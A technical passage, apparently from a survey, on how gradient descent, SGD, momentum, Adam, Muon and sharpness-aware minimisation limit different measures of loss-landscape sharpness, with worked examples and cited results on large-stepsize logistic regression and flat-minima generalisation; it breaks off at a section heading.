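For a scalar loss l, consider gradient descent on l(xy). If l has its minimum at z*, the product z = xy roughly follows gradient descent on l alone, with effective learning rate η(x² + y²). The identity for the imbalance becomes

x′² − y′² = (x² − y²)(1 − η²l′(xy)²)

Gan uses these two facts to find out which losses bring the sharpness close to 2/η. The criterion is the product-stability of l at its minimum:

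α = 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″

A positive α means that gradient descent on l alone, with a learning rate slightly above 2/l″, settles into a small oscillation between two points. In the model l(xy) the oscillation slowly reduces the imbalance. That lowers the effective learning rate, which in turn shrinks the oscillation, until the sharpness is just under the threshold and the run converges. The final sharpness is

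2/η − (3(l″)⁴/α)η

plus a smaller correction of order η^(5/3). The starting point has to be close to the set of minima, with a sharpness slightly but clearly above 2/η, and η has to be small.

For a chain of four weights, two equal to x and two equal to y, with the loss (z² − 1)², the derivatives of the loss at z = 1 are l″ = 8, l‴ = 24 and l⁗ = 24. These give α = 1,536 and a final sharpness of about 2/η − 8η, which is 199.92 at η = 0.01. The formula does not change if training starts farther above the threshold.

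Ordinary squared loss has α = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply. With a learning rate above 2/l″, gradient descent on squared loss alone can't settle into a small oscillation. This fits the calculation for the two-parameter loss, where the final sharpness depends on the starting point.

Gan also proves that binary cross-entropy has positive α everywhere, so the theorem applies whenever the target gives the loss a finite minimum. For a target of ½, l″ is ¼ and α is 1/32, so the final sharpness is about 2/η − 0.375η. To test whether the idea is relevant to networks, Gan measured a many-parameter version of α in a small tanh network on two CIFAR-10 classes and found that it was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around the threshold. But the theorem covers only runs that start close to the set of minima and does not explain progressive sharpening.

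Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases*, look at starting points farther away. They classify losses by a "degree of regularity", which in their family of examples is roughly the power at which the loss grows far from its minimum. When the degree is low, the loss stays flat away from the minima, and large learning rates first move the run into a flat region, where the sharpness then climbs to within about η of 2/η. Balancing and an early spike in the loss occur in the same runs.

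With a high degree, the loss is steep far from the minima, and from many starting points these effects don't appear and the sharpness ends below about 1/η instead of near 2/η. Wang and colleagues explain that runs starting very close to the minima are an exception, and these are the runs that the theorem about positive α covers. This is why the result above can hold for the four-weight loss (z² − 1)², even though its degree of 4 counts as high. In their experiments with neural networks, the choice of loss and activation function also determined whether these effects appeared, and batch normalisation could restore them.

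### Logistic regression, where no finite minimum exists

Classification needs a separate treatment. Take a linear classifier with weight vector w and n examples xᵢ of length at most 1, and flip the sign of every example with a negative label. The classifier gets example i right when its margin mᵢ = w·xᵢ is positive. The logistic loss is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ))

The results below assume that some w classifies every example correctly, so the loss has no finite minimum.

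In this model a low loss guarantees a low sharpness. Let qᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. Example i contributes qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ to the sum that makes up the Hessian, so its curvature is at most qᵢ in any direction. Since qᵢ is never larger than log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)), averaging over the examples gives

S(w) ≤ L(w)

Once the loss is below 2/η, the sharpness is also below 2/η. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that if the loss is at most 1/η at some step, it falls at every later step.

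Low sharpness does not imply that the run is stable. The table shows gradient descent at η = 100 from w = 0 with the two examples (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.45). The sharpness threshold, 2/η, is 0.02.

| Step | Loss | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.0052 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 4.82 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.0086 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.0037 |

After the first step, the sharpness stays below the threshold, yet the loss keeps rising until step 3. At each of steps 1 to 3, one example is badly misclassified, so its loss is almost linear and has little curvature. The next step jumps across the high-curvature region and misclassifies the other example. By step 4 both are classified correctly, and the loss falls from then on.

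### How long the unstable phase lasts

Each step in the unstable phase also moves w along the max-margin direction. Let γ be the smallest margin of any example when w is the unit vector in that direction. Wu and colleagues prove that for large η the phase lasts at most on the order of η/γ² steps, because w gains at least on the order of γ along this direction at every step, but its length cannot exceed about η/γ. The loss t steps after the phase ends is at most about 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors.

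A larger learning rate η raises the bound on the length of the unstable phase but speeds up the stable phase. With a budget of T steps, setting η proportional to T gives a loss of about 1/T². On one dataset of two examples, a run whose loss never rises cannot do better than order 1/T, so the oscillation is necessary for the faster rate.

The bound on the length of the unstable phase turned out to be too pessimistic. In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) trained on 256 MNIST digits and found that the phase did not get longer as η increased. They proved this for two-dimensional data. To stay unstable, the run must keep jumping over the region of low loss, which widens in proportion to the distance covered along the max-margin direction. Each jump must therefore be longer than the last, and it increases that distance by at least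 a factor of 1 + γ². This exponential growth limits the phase to about n/γ + 1/γ² steps, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the size of η. They conjectured that the length is also independent of η in higher dimensions.

Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved the conjecture. For n examples in d dimensions and a small enough margin, the longest possible unstable phase grows as (log η)^k, where k = min(n, d) − 2. With three or more examples, an example that the model already classifies well can have almost no influence on the updates while the updates from the others slowly reduce its margin. Eventually it influences the updates again and disturbs the run. The construction repeats this about log η times, and each further example and dimension together can add another factor of log η.

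*Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) reaches a similar upper bound by a different method, with a larger exponent that depends on the margin and the rank of the data. It also shows that if the margin γ is at least 1/√2, no unstable phase occurs at any learning rate, because no two examples point in conflicting directions and so a step never reduces any example's margin.

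For a fixed dataset, the length of the phase does not depend on η once η is large enough. Musat and Boumal (2026) prove this for any number of classes and dimensions in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*. As η grows, w/η behaves more and more like the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects misclassified examples. The perceptron finds a perfect classifier within about 4n/γ² steps, and gradient descent follows it closely enough to do the same. Raising η further then makes the loss at that step as small as desired. This is compatible with the growth Wen and colleagues found, because their worst-case dataset changes with η. How large η has to be depends on the dataset, not only on n and γ.

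| Work | Setting | Bound on the unstable phase | Loss after T steps with a suitable η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Any dimension | Order η/γ² for large η | About 1/T² |
| Crawshaw and Liu | Two dimensions | About n/γ + 1/γ² | Any target, once T exceeds a fixed number |
| Gong and Li | Any dimension | Order (log η)^p | exp(−(T/C)^(1/p)) |
| Wen and colleagues | At least three examples and dimensions | Order (log η)^k | (C/T)·exp(−aT^(1/k)) |
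| Musat and Boumal | One fixed dataset, any number of classes | About 4n/γ² | Any target, once T exceeds a fixed number |

Here p, C and a are positive constants that depend on the data, and C and a differ between rows.

These proofs track the loss and the margins, and use sharpness only through the bound that it cannot exceed the loss. The self-stabilisation analysis by Tarmoun and colleagues uses curvature more directly. In logistic regression, sharpness also keeps falling after the unstable phase instead of staying near 2/η. Wu and colleagues therefore say that their theory does not settle the question of progressive sharpening.

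A small quadratic penalty on the weights gives the loss a finite minimum again. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that once the loss reaches about 1/(15η), or (log 2)/n if that is smaller, it stays at or below that level. This requires the penalty's coefficient to be at most a small multiple of γ²/η², with similar limits that involve n.

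## Other measures of sharpness and the algorithms that control them

Full-batch gradient descent limits the largest Hessian eigenvalue because, on a quadratic loss, that eigenvalue determines whether its steps diverge. Other training algorithms take different kinds of steps and limit other functions of the curvature. Several of these functions are also used as definitions of sharpness, and they can rank two minima differently by flatness.

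### The main alternatives

Let θ* be a minimum with Hessian H and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_p, none of them negative. The closest relative of worst-case sharpness is the largest loss increase in a ball of radius ρ:

max L(θ* + δ) − L(θ*) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Within a ball of small radius ρ around a minimum, the largest increase in loss is about (ρ²/2)λ₁, so it ranks minima in the same order as the top eigenvalue. The measure of Keskar and colleagues uses a box instead, which can change the ranking. If H is diagonal, the largest increase in a small box of half-width ε is about (ε²/2)·tr H, because a corner of the box lies at distance ε along every axis.

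The average loss increase under a random shift of length ρ is also proportional to the trace. A random unit vector has an average squared component of 1/p along each eigenvector, so the average increase is (ρ²/2p)·tr H.

The Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F = √(λ₁² + … + λ_p²) lies between the other two. If k eigenvalues are non-zero, then

λ₁ ≤ ‖H‖_F ≤ tr H ≤ kλ₁

A limit on the trace therefore limits the sharpness too, while a limit on the sharpness allows a trace k times as large.

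Sharpness can also be measured by the volume of the low-loss region, which is the set of shifts δ that raise the loss by at most ε. In the quadratic approximation this region is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2ε/λᵢ), so its volume is proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂⋯λ_p). A single zero eigenvalue makes the volume infinite, so a useful version has to count only the part of the region within some distance of the minimum.

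The table compares two minima with four parameters each. One has a single steep direction and the other curves moderately in every direction.

| Measure | Eigenvalues (10, 0, 0, 0) | Eigenvalues (5, 5, 5, 5) | Flatter minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness λ₁ | 10 | 5 | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
| Largest loss increase, ρ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
| Trace | 10 | 20 | (10, 0, 0, 0) |
| Average loss increase, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | (10, 0, 0, 0) |
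| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Share of the unit ball where the loss rises by at most 0.05 | 17% | 0.04% | (10, 0, 0, 0) |

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues' result that rescaling a ReLU network can make it arbitrarily sharp without changing its function has a short proof. Let A be the diagonal matrix that multiplies a hidden layer's incoming weights θ₁ by α > 0 and divides its outgoing weights θ₂ by α, so L(Aθ) = L(θ). Differentiating twice gives

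H(Aθ) = A⁻¹H(θ)A⁻¹

The diagonal entries of H for θ₂ grow by a factor α², and those for θ₁ shrink by the same factor. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, at least one diagonal entry is positive. We can make that entry as large as we like by choosing a very large α if it belongs to θ₂, or an α close to zero if it belongs to θ₁. The top eigenvalue λ₁ is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it also grows without limit. So do the trace and the Frobenius norm, because they are never smaller than λ₁ at a minimum.

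The full volume of the low-loss region does not depend on the scale of the weights, but it can be infinite and the same for every minimum, which makes it useless for comparing them. For the two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)², the points with |ab − 1| ≤ 0.1 and a > 0 form a strip around the hyperbola ab = 1 whose width in b is 0.2/a. The integral of 0.2/a over all positive a is infinite, and the same strip surrounds every minimum on the branch. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume. The volume of only the part near the minimum is finite, but it depends on the scale of the weights.

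Normalised measures solve the problem by judging each shift relative to the size of the parameter it changes. ASAM, a training method that Deng and Pang (2026) discuss in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, searches the neighbourhood ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ, where T is a diagonal matrix of parameter scales. With T = diag(|θᵢ|), the largest loss increase at a minimum is

(ρ²/2) · λ_max(THT)

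Rescaling the layers turns T into AT and H into A⁻¹HA⁻¹, and the two changes cancel. At every minimum of the two-parameter loss, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), THT has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The drawback is that a parameter equal to zero contributes nothing to THT, however sharply the loss curves along it. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* lists three other rescaling-invariant measures: the Fisher-Rao metric, normalised flatness and relative flatness. Spherical sharpness is invariant only to changes in the overall length of the weight vector.

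Dinh and colleagues' construction shows that very sharp versions of a good solution exist, but not that training finds them. Gradient descent with learning rate η almost never converges to a solution whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. The original parameters matter for training because gradient descent takes its steps in them.

### SGD with one example per step

Suppose a model with a single output fits every training example exactly under squared loss, and let gᵢ be the gradient of its output on example i. If each batch contains one random example, SGD changes a small displacement δ from the minimum to

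δ ← δ − ηgᵢ(gᵢ · δ)

*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* defines such a minimum as linearly stable if, for any distribution of the initial displacement, the Frobenius norm of the average of δδᵀ never exceeds its initial value. This is stricter than the earlier definition by Wu, Ma and E, which lets the distance grow by a constant factor. The paper proves that linear stability requires tr H ≤ 2/η.

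To see why, start with a random δ whose components are independent with variance 1. The average of (gᵢ · δ)² is then ‖gᵢ‖², and one step changes the average of ‖δ‖² by

−2η · (average of ‖gᵢ‖²) + η² · (average of ‖gᵢ‖⁴)

The average of ‖gᵢ‖² over the examples is tr H, and the average of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ is at least (tr H)², so the displacement grows if tr H is above 2/η. The Frobenius norm must then grow too, since all directions started with equal variance.

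Both spectra in the table can arise with four training examples. The eigenvalues are (10, 0, 0, 0) if all four output gradients are the same vector with squared length 10, and (5, 5, 5, 5) if the gradients are perpendicular to each other, each with squared length 20.

| Eigenvalues | Largest stable η, full batch | Largest stable η, one example per step |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
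| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

At η = 0.15, SGD stays near the minimum with the single steep direction. It leaves the other minimum because each step there multiplies the component along the chosen gradient by 1 − 0.15 × 20 = −2. Full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.3 leaves the minimum with the single steep direction and stays near the other.

In 2021, Ma and Ying derived an earlier bound on the trace, 2p/η, which is too loose to be of much use for a network with millions of parameters. Removing the factor p makes the condition useful for large models. It still applies only very close to an exact fit, and many runs at large learning rates fluctuate at low loss without converging.

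For that phase the paper uses a weaker condition, which it calls loss stability. Assume that the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the loss, and write it as 2L·N for some matrix N. The noise then raises the expected loss by about ½η²·tr(H · 2L·N) at each step. Since the loss cannot be negative, the expected loss after a step is at least η²·tr(HN) times the current loss, up to higher-order terms. It grows exponentially unless tr(HN) ≤ 1/η². If the noise also lines up with the curvature, so that tr(HN) ≥ μ‖H‖_F² for a constant μ, then

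‖H‖_F ≤ 1/(η√μ)

This bound holds even if SGD does not converge, and it covers noise from sources other than mini-batches. In the paper's experiments on small models, SGD converged, the trace was close to 2/η, and the Frobenius bound was loose.

### Noisy labels

The noise of ordinary SGD vanishes once every example fits exactly, so SGD has no reason to move from one exact fit to another. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied a version in which the noise never stops. At every step it adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to each label in the batch. They proved that this algorithm comes close to a stationary point of L + cR, where c = ησ²/B for batch size B, and

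R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2) = Σᵢ (λᵢ/4 + ηλᵢ²/16 + η²λᵢ³/48 + …)

The mechanism resembles self-stabilisation, except that noise rather than instability causes the displacement. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλᵢ and adds noise of variance ηcλᵢ. The variance vᵢ of the displacement settles where vᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ)²vᵢ + ηcλᵢ, which gives vᵢ = c/(2 − ηλᵢ). Through the third-order term of the loss, these displacements push the parameters in the direction −½Σᵢ vᵢ∇λᵢ, which is exactly −c∇R.

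At small learning rates every curved direction jitters by about the same amount, so R is a quarter of the trace. R is 2.5 for the eigenvalues (10, 0, 0, 0) and 5 for (5, 5, 5, 5). As η approaches 2/λ₁, the steepest direction jitters far more than the rest and dominates the penalty. Above η ≈ 0.18 the first set of eigenvalues has the larger penalty, and at η = 0.19 the penalties are 7.9 for the first set and 6.8 for the second. Raising the learning rate therefore shifts the algorithm's penalty from something close to the trace to something closer to the top eigenvalue.

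The theorem requires η to stay a fixed fraction below the stability limit, so it does not cover training at the edge of stability. It also assumes that training starts near an almost perfect fit. In experiments, Damian, Ma and Lee started from such fits, which had 100% training accuracy but poor test accuracy, and training with noisy labels moved the parameters to flatter minimisers.

### The gap under mini-batches

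With ordinary mini-batches, gradient noise holds the sharpness below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* measured this effect on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. The sharpness of a small tanh network settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network it fell much more, from about 202 with the full batch to 131 with batches of 50.

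The formula derived in that paper makes the gap inversely proportional to the batch size, but the best-fitting power law for the tanh network had an exponent of −1.27. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found no such law across several architectures and learning rates, since their log-log plots of the gap were not straight lines. The two results are not quite comparable, because the tanh fit covers batch sizes of 50 to 1,000 and measures the gap from the full-batch run, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano measure it from 2/η.

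Their experiments also suggest why a simple law might fail. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training, the sharpness rose but levelled off lower than in a run that used the smaller rate from the start. The final sharpness therefore depends on the training path as well as on η and the batch size. The formula can account for this only through the landscape quantities α and β, which must be measured during training.

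### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano propose a different quantity that does settle at 2/η. Let g_B and H_B be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch B. The batch sharpness is

(average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B) / (average of ‖g_B‖²)

with both averages over batches. It measures how strongly the loss on a batch curves along the step that SGD takes for that batch. To second order, the step changes the loss on its own batch by

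−η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B

The average change is negative exactly when the batch sharpness is below 2/η. With the full batch, batch sharpness becomes the curvature along the gradient, which equals the top eigenvalue if the gradient is aligned with the top eigenvector.

Batch sharpness can be far larger than sharpness. With one example per batch and a nearly exact fit, g_B = rᵢgᵢ and H_B ≈ gᵢgᵢᵀ, where rᵢ is the error on the example. Batch sharpness is then a weighted average of the squared lengths ‖gᵢ‖². If these lengths are all equal, it equals the trace, and the threshold 2/η matches the linear stability condition. For the four perpendicular gradients above, the sharpness is 5 and the batch sharpness is 20.

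In a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size tested. Once the batch sharpness reached 2/η, the ordinary sharpness stopped rising, at a lower level for smaller batches.

A steady value alone would be weak evidence of instability, because SGD oscillates even when it is stable. For example, if the loss is the average of ½(x − aᵢ)² over many numbers aᵢ, every batch has curvature 1, and SGD at η = 0.5 keeps oscillating around the mean without diverging. In any such steady oscillation the average change in loss is zero, so the ratio (average of g_BᵀHg_B)/‖∇L‖² equals 2/η whatever the curvature. This ratio, which uses the full Hessian H in place of H_B, therefore can't be used to distinguish harmless oscillation from instability.

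Andreyev and Beneventano separated the effects of batch sharpness and ordinary sharpness by changing the learning rate η or the batch size during training. Raising η or shrinking the batch made the loss spike only if the batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. The ordinary sharpness was below both the old and new thresholds, so it could not have caused the spike. They also proved that, on a quadratic approximation with η ≤ 2/λ₁, the mean squared batch gradient grows exponentially when the batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a constant times η.

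They then replaced the batches with full-batch gradients plus artificial noise. Noise that randomly reweighted the training examples held the sharpness well below 2/η, because it varies the Hessian as well as the gradient, but Gaussian noise with the same variance as SGD's noise in each parameter did not. All these results come from image classifiers trained with squared loss and without momentum.

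### Momentum and other memory

With the full batch, Polyak momentum raises the stability threshold from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that small batches reverse this effect. The table shows where the batch sharpness levels off, with values for η = 0.005 and β = 0.9.

| Method | Small batches | Large batches |
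|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 2/η = 400 | 2/η = 400 |
| Polyak momentum | 2(1 − β)/η = 40 | 2(1 + β)/η = 760 |
| Nesterov momentum | 2(1 − β)/η = 40 | 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)η) ≈ 271 |

Andreyev and colleagues show that when noise dominates, stability depends on the effective learning rate η/(1 − β), which accounts for the accumulation of past gradients. In their experiments, momentum with learning rate η and plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β) reached about the same sharpness by different paths.

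On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, "small" meant at most 16 images per batch. The level rises gradually with batch size between the two extremes, and much practical CIFAR-10 training falls in this middle range. No theorem yet shows that crossing these levels causes divergence with momentum, so batch sharpness is only an indicator. The evidence for instability again comes from loss spikes after a change of settings.

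In Andreyev and colleagues' account, momentum amplifies mini-batch noise instead of averaging it out. This is a different explanation for the flatter minima that Bolte and colleagues found with momentum.

Lee and Lee treat all momentum-type optimisers at once, as filters that move the parameters by a weighted sum of past gradients. If qⱼ is the weight on the gradient from j steps ago, a displacement proportional to zᵗ on a quadratic with curvature S satisfies

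z − 1 + ηS·Q(z) = 0, where Q(z) = Σⱼ qⱼz⁻ʲ

The optimiser is stable while every solution z has absolute value below 1. For Polyak momentum, Q(z) = 1/(1 − β/z), and a solution reaches z = −1 when ηS = 2(1 + β), the known threshold. Other optimisers lose stability at other points of the unit circle. One of those tested loses stability at an angle of 30 degrees, so its oscillation repeats every 12 steps instead of every two.

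The sum of the optimiser's filter weights, Q(1), only rescales the learning rate, which is why the ten optimisers in Lee and Lee's experiments shared one sharpness curve below their stability limits. The shape of the filter sets the constant in the threshold. The curve differed between a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision Transformer. These runs used large batches, which avoid the reversal that small batches cause. Lee and Lee left out optimisers that scale each parameter separately, such as Adam.

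### Adaptive optimisers

Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, divides each parameter's step by a running root-mean-square of its recent gradients. Its update is

θ ← θ − ηP⁻¹m

where m is a running average of the gradients and the diagonal matrix P, the preconditioner, holds the divisors. If P were constant, the change of variables φ = P^(1/2)θ would turn this into ordinary momentum on a loss with Hessian P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is the preconditioned sharpness. Its threshold is (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), where β₁ is the momentum coefficient, or 38/η for the usual β₁ = 0.9. This is ten times Polyak's 3.8/η because Adam averages the gradients instead of adding them up.

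In practice P changes at every step, so the calculation may not apply. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested its prediction in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* by training a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam at various learning rates and averaging coefficients. The preconditioned sharpness settled near the predicted threshold each time. The same happened with seven related optimisers, each with its own threshold, and with Adam on three convolutional networks. At extremely small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off below the threshold.

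The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, but the rise mostly stopped when Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues froze P at its value from the middle of a run and trained again from scratch. The one-parameter loss ½ax² shows why adaptation removes the limit on ordinary sharpness. If the parameter oscillates steadily between x and −x, the gradient always has size a|x|, so P settles at a|x|. The preconditioned curvature is then a/(a|x|) = 1/|x|, which equals 38/η when |x| = η/38, whatever the value of a. If the loss becomes steeper, Adam divides by a larger number, so it can move into regions that gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would have to leave. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that this is most likely when the learning rate is small or old gradients drop out of P quickly.

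Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, extend the idea to algorithms that measure the length of a step differently. For any norm, they define the generalised sharpness as

max dᵀHd over all d with ‖d‖ = 1

The ordinary norm gives back the top eigenvalue, and the norm ‖P^(1/2)d‖ gives the preconditioned sharpness. If the length of a step is its largest single coordinate, the corresponding algorithm moves every parameter by the same amount:

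θ ← θ − η‖∇L‖₁ · sign(∇L)

For a diagonal Hessian, the generalised sharpness under this norm is the trace, as with the box measure. For eigenvalues (5, 5, 5, 5), it is 20. If the displacement is s along every axis, one step changes each displacement to s(1 − 20η), which is smaller in magnitude only if η < 2/20 = 0.1.

When Islamov and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 with this algorithm, the generalised sharpness levelled off near 2/η, while the top eigenvalue stayed well below that value. Computing the generalised sharpness exactly is NP-hard for a general Hessian, so they estimate it by a local search from several random starts, which can miss the true value.

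One of the algorithms in their framework, spectral gradient descent, underlies Muon, a recent optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that, under Muon, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian does not settle at a threshold. The paper suggests that Muon's steps align poorly with the eigenvectors of that matrix, but does not explain what keeps training stable. This need not contradict Islamov and colleagues, who track a different measure, the generalised sharpness, for a related algorithm.

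### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method by Foret and colleagues, lowers sharpness on purpose. Its stated goal is to minimise the worst loss within distance ρ:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε) over all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Solving the inner problem exactly would be expensive, so SAM replaces the worst direction with the gradient direction. It also ignores how that direction changes with θ. The resulting update takes one step uphill and uses the gradient found there:

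θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

Wen, Ma and Li showed that these shortcuts matter. They compared three objectives: the loss in the worst direction, which is SAM's stated goal; the loss in the ascent direction, L(θ + ρ∇L/‖∇L‖); and the average loss over random directions, which generalisation proofs for SAM use. For small ρ, they worked out which minimisers on a manifold each objective prefers and which ones the SAM update moves towards.

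| Objective or algorithm | Quantity it lowers among minimisers | (10, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction loss | Top eigenvalue | 10 | 5 |
| Ascent-direction loss | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | 10 | 5 |
| Average-direction loss | Trace | 10 | 20 |
| SAM update, full batch | Top eigenvalue | 10 | 5 |
| SAM update, one example per step | Trace | 10 | 20 |

The ascent-direction loss is the odd case, because minimising it need not reduce the largest curvature. Close to a minimiser, it exceeds L by about (ρ²/2) times the curvature along the gradient. An optimiser can make this excess small by approaching the manifold of minimisers along the direction of least curvature, since the gradient then points along that direction too.

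The SAM update drops part of the gradient of that objective, and the omission turns out to help. On a quadratic with Hessian H, each step multiplies the component of θ along the i-th eigenvector by

1 − ηλᵢ − ηρλᵢ²/‖Hθ‖

As θ approaches the minimum, ‖Hθ‖ shrinks and the last term grows, most strongly for the largest eigenvalue. The top component ends up oscillating at a distance of ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁) from the minimum while the others die out. The gradient then points along the top eigenvector, so the uphill step lands a distance ρ up the steepest wall. There the third-order term adds ½ρ²∇S to the gradient, just as oscillation does in self-stabilisation. If τ is ηρ² times the number of steps, the drift along the manifold Γ is

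dθ/dτ = −½∇_Γ S(θ)

For the loss (1 + x²)y² from the earlier worked example, this gives dx/dτ = −2x. Moving from x = 2 to x = 1 takes τ = 0.35, or about 3,500 steps at η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. Normalised gradient descent took 43,900 steps at the same learning rate.

The theorem makes the same assumptions about the manifold as the one by Arora and colleagues, including a distinct top eigenvalue. It also requires ρ to be much smaller than η, which is not true in the example and often not true in practice. For this loss, the rate follows directly from the update, because the gradient at the uphill point has an x-component of about 2xρ².

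With one example per step, SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian. Near an exact fit, the loss on example i curves only along gᵢ, so the top eigenvalue of its Hessian is proportional to ‖gᵢ‖². Each step lowers this eigenvalue for one example, and over many steps SAM lowers the average across examples, which is proportional to tr H. For batch sizes between one example and the full dataset, the gradient may not align with the top eigenvector, so the result does not apply.

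### A moving threshold for SAM

SAM also has its own edge of stability. Long and Bartlett (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, derived it from a single step on a quadratic loss. If the gradient has length G and points along a direction with curvature S, the gradient at the uphill point is 1 + ρS/G times as long. The step lowers the loss as long as η(1 + ρS/G)S < 2, and solving for S gives the threshold

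S < (G/2ρ) · (√(1 + 8ρ/(ηG)) − 1)

This threshold becomes 2/η when ρ goes to zero. For any other ρ, it depends on the gradient and falls as the gradient shrinks during training. The table gives values for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, where gradient descent has a threshold of 20.

| Gradient length G | SAM threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 |

Long and Bartlett trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small Transformer on text by Shakespeare. In all three, the operator norm of the Hessian stayed close to the SAM threshold, including at some learning rates too small for gradient descent to reach the edge of stability at 2/η. With ρ = 0.1 on MNIST, the norm was about ten times smaller than under gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, it was several orders of magnitude below 2/η.

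The sharpness fell early, while the training loss was still large. The manifold theorem therefore misses part of what SAM does, since it describes a slow drift after the loss is almost zero. The top three eigenvalues on MNIST were also nearly equal, as one would expect if SAM keeps reducing whichever is largest. This violates the theorem's assumption of a distinct top eigenvalue.

Deng and Pang derived a limit for mini-batches. Near an exact fit, under assumptions about how the noise lines up with the curvature, a minimum that is stable for SAM satisfies

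λ₁ ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

where b is the batch size and Γ here is an upper bound on the average gradient length during training. They trained 900 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with different values of ρ, η and b. A larger ρ went with a smaller top eigenvalue across the batch sizes and learning rates, as the bound suggests, although this tests the direction of the effect and not the cube root. Test accuracy, however, could get worse when ρ became too large, even as the top eigenvalue went on falling.

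## Does a smaller top eigenvalue mean better generalisation?

Deng and Pang saw test accuracy drop at large ρ, which contradicts the simplest form of the flat-minima hypothesis, that lower sharpness means better generalisation. In other experiments, lower sharpness does come with better generalisation. Theory partly explains these mixed results, because a limit on the top eigenvalue rules out memorisation for some kinds of data but not for others.

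### Why flatness might help

Intuitively, a smaller top eigenvalue S could help if the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss but its minimum is shifted by a small δ. By the worst-case formula, a model at the training minimum would then have a test loss at most ½S‖δ‖² above the lowest possible value. In reality the two losses differ by more than a shift, and even in this idealised case the average increase over random shifts depends on the Hessian's trace.

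Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued from description length, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains. At a flat minimum, a rough value for each parameter is good enough, so the model has a short description and is simple in that sense. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, an error of √(2ε/λ) raises the loss by ε, so the number of bits needed grows like ½ log₂ λ. Making one direction 100 times as sharp adds only about 3.3 bits. The total depends on all the eigenvalues, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a minimum should be equally flat for each parameter.

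Sharpness also appears in PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the test error of a randomly perturbed model. Lei Wu and Weijie Su point out in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that such a bound applies to the average over perturbed copies, not to the trained model. A quantity can also appear in a valid bound and predict generalisation poorly. For example, VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity, is typically higher in models that generalise better, although its bounds suggest the opposite.

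### The early evidence

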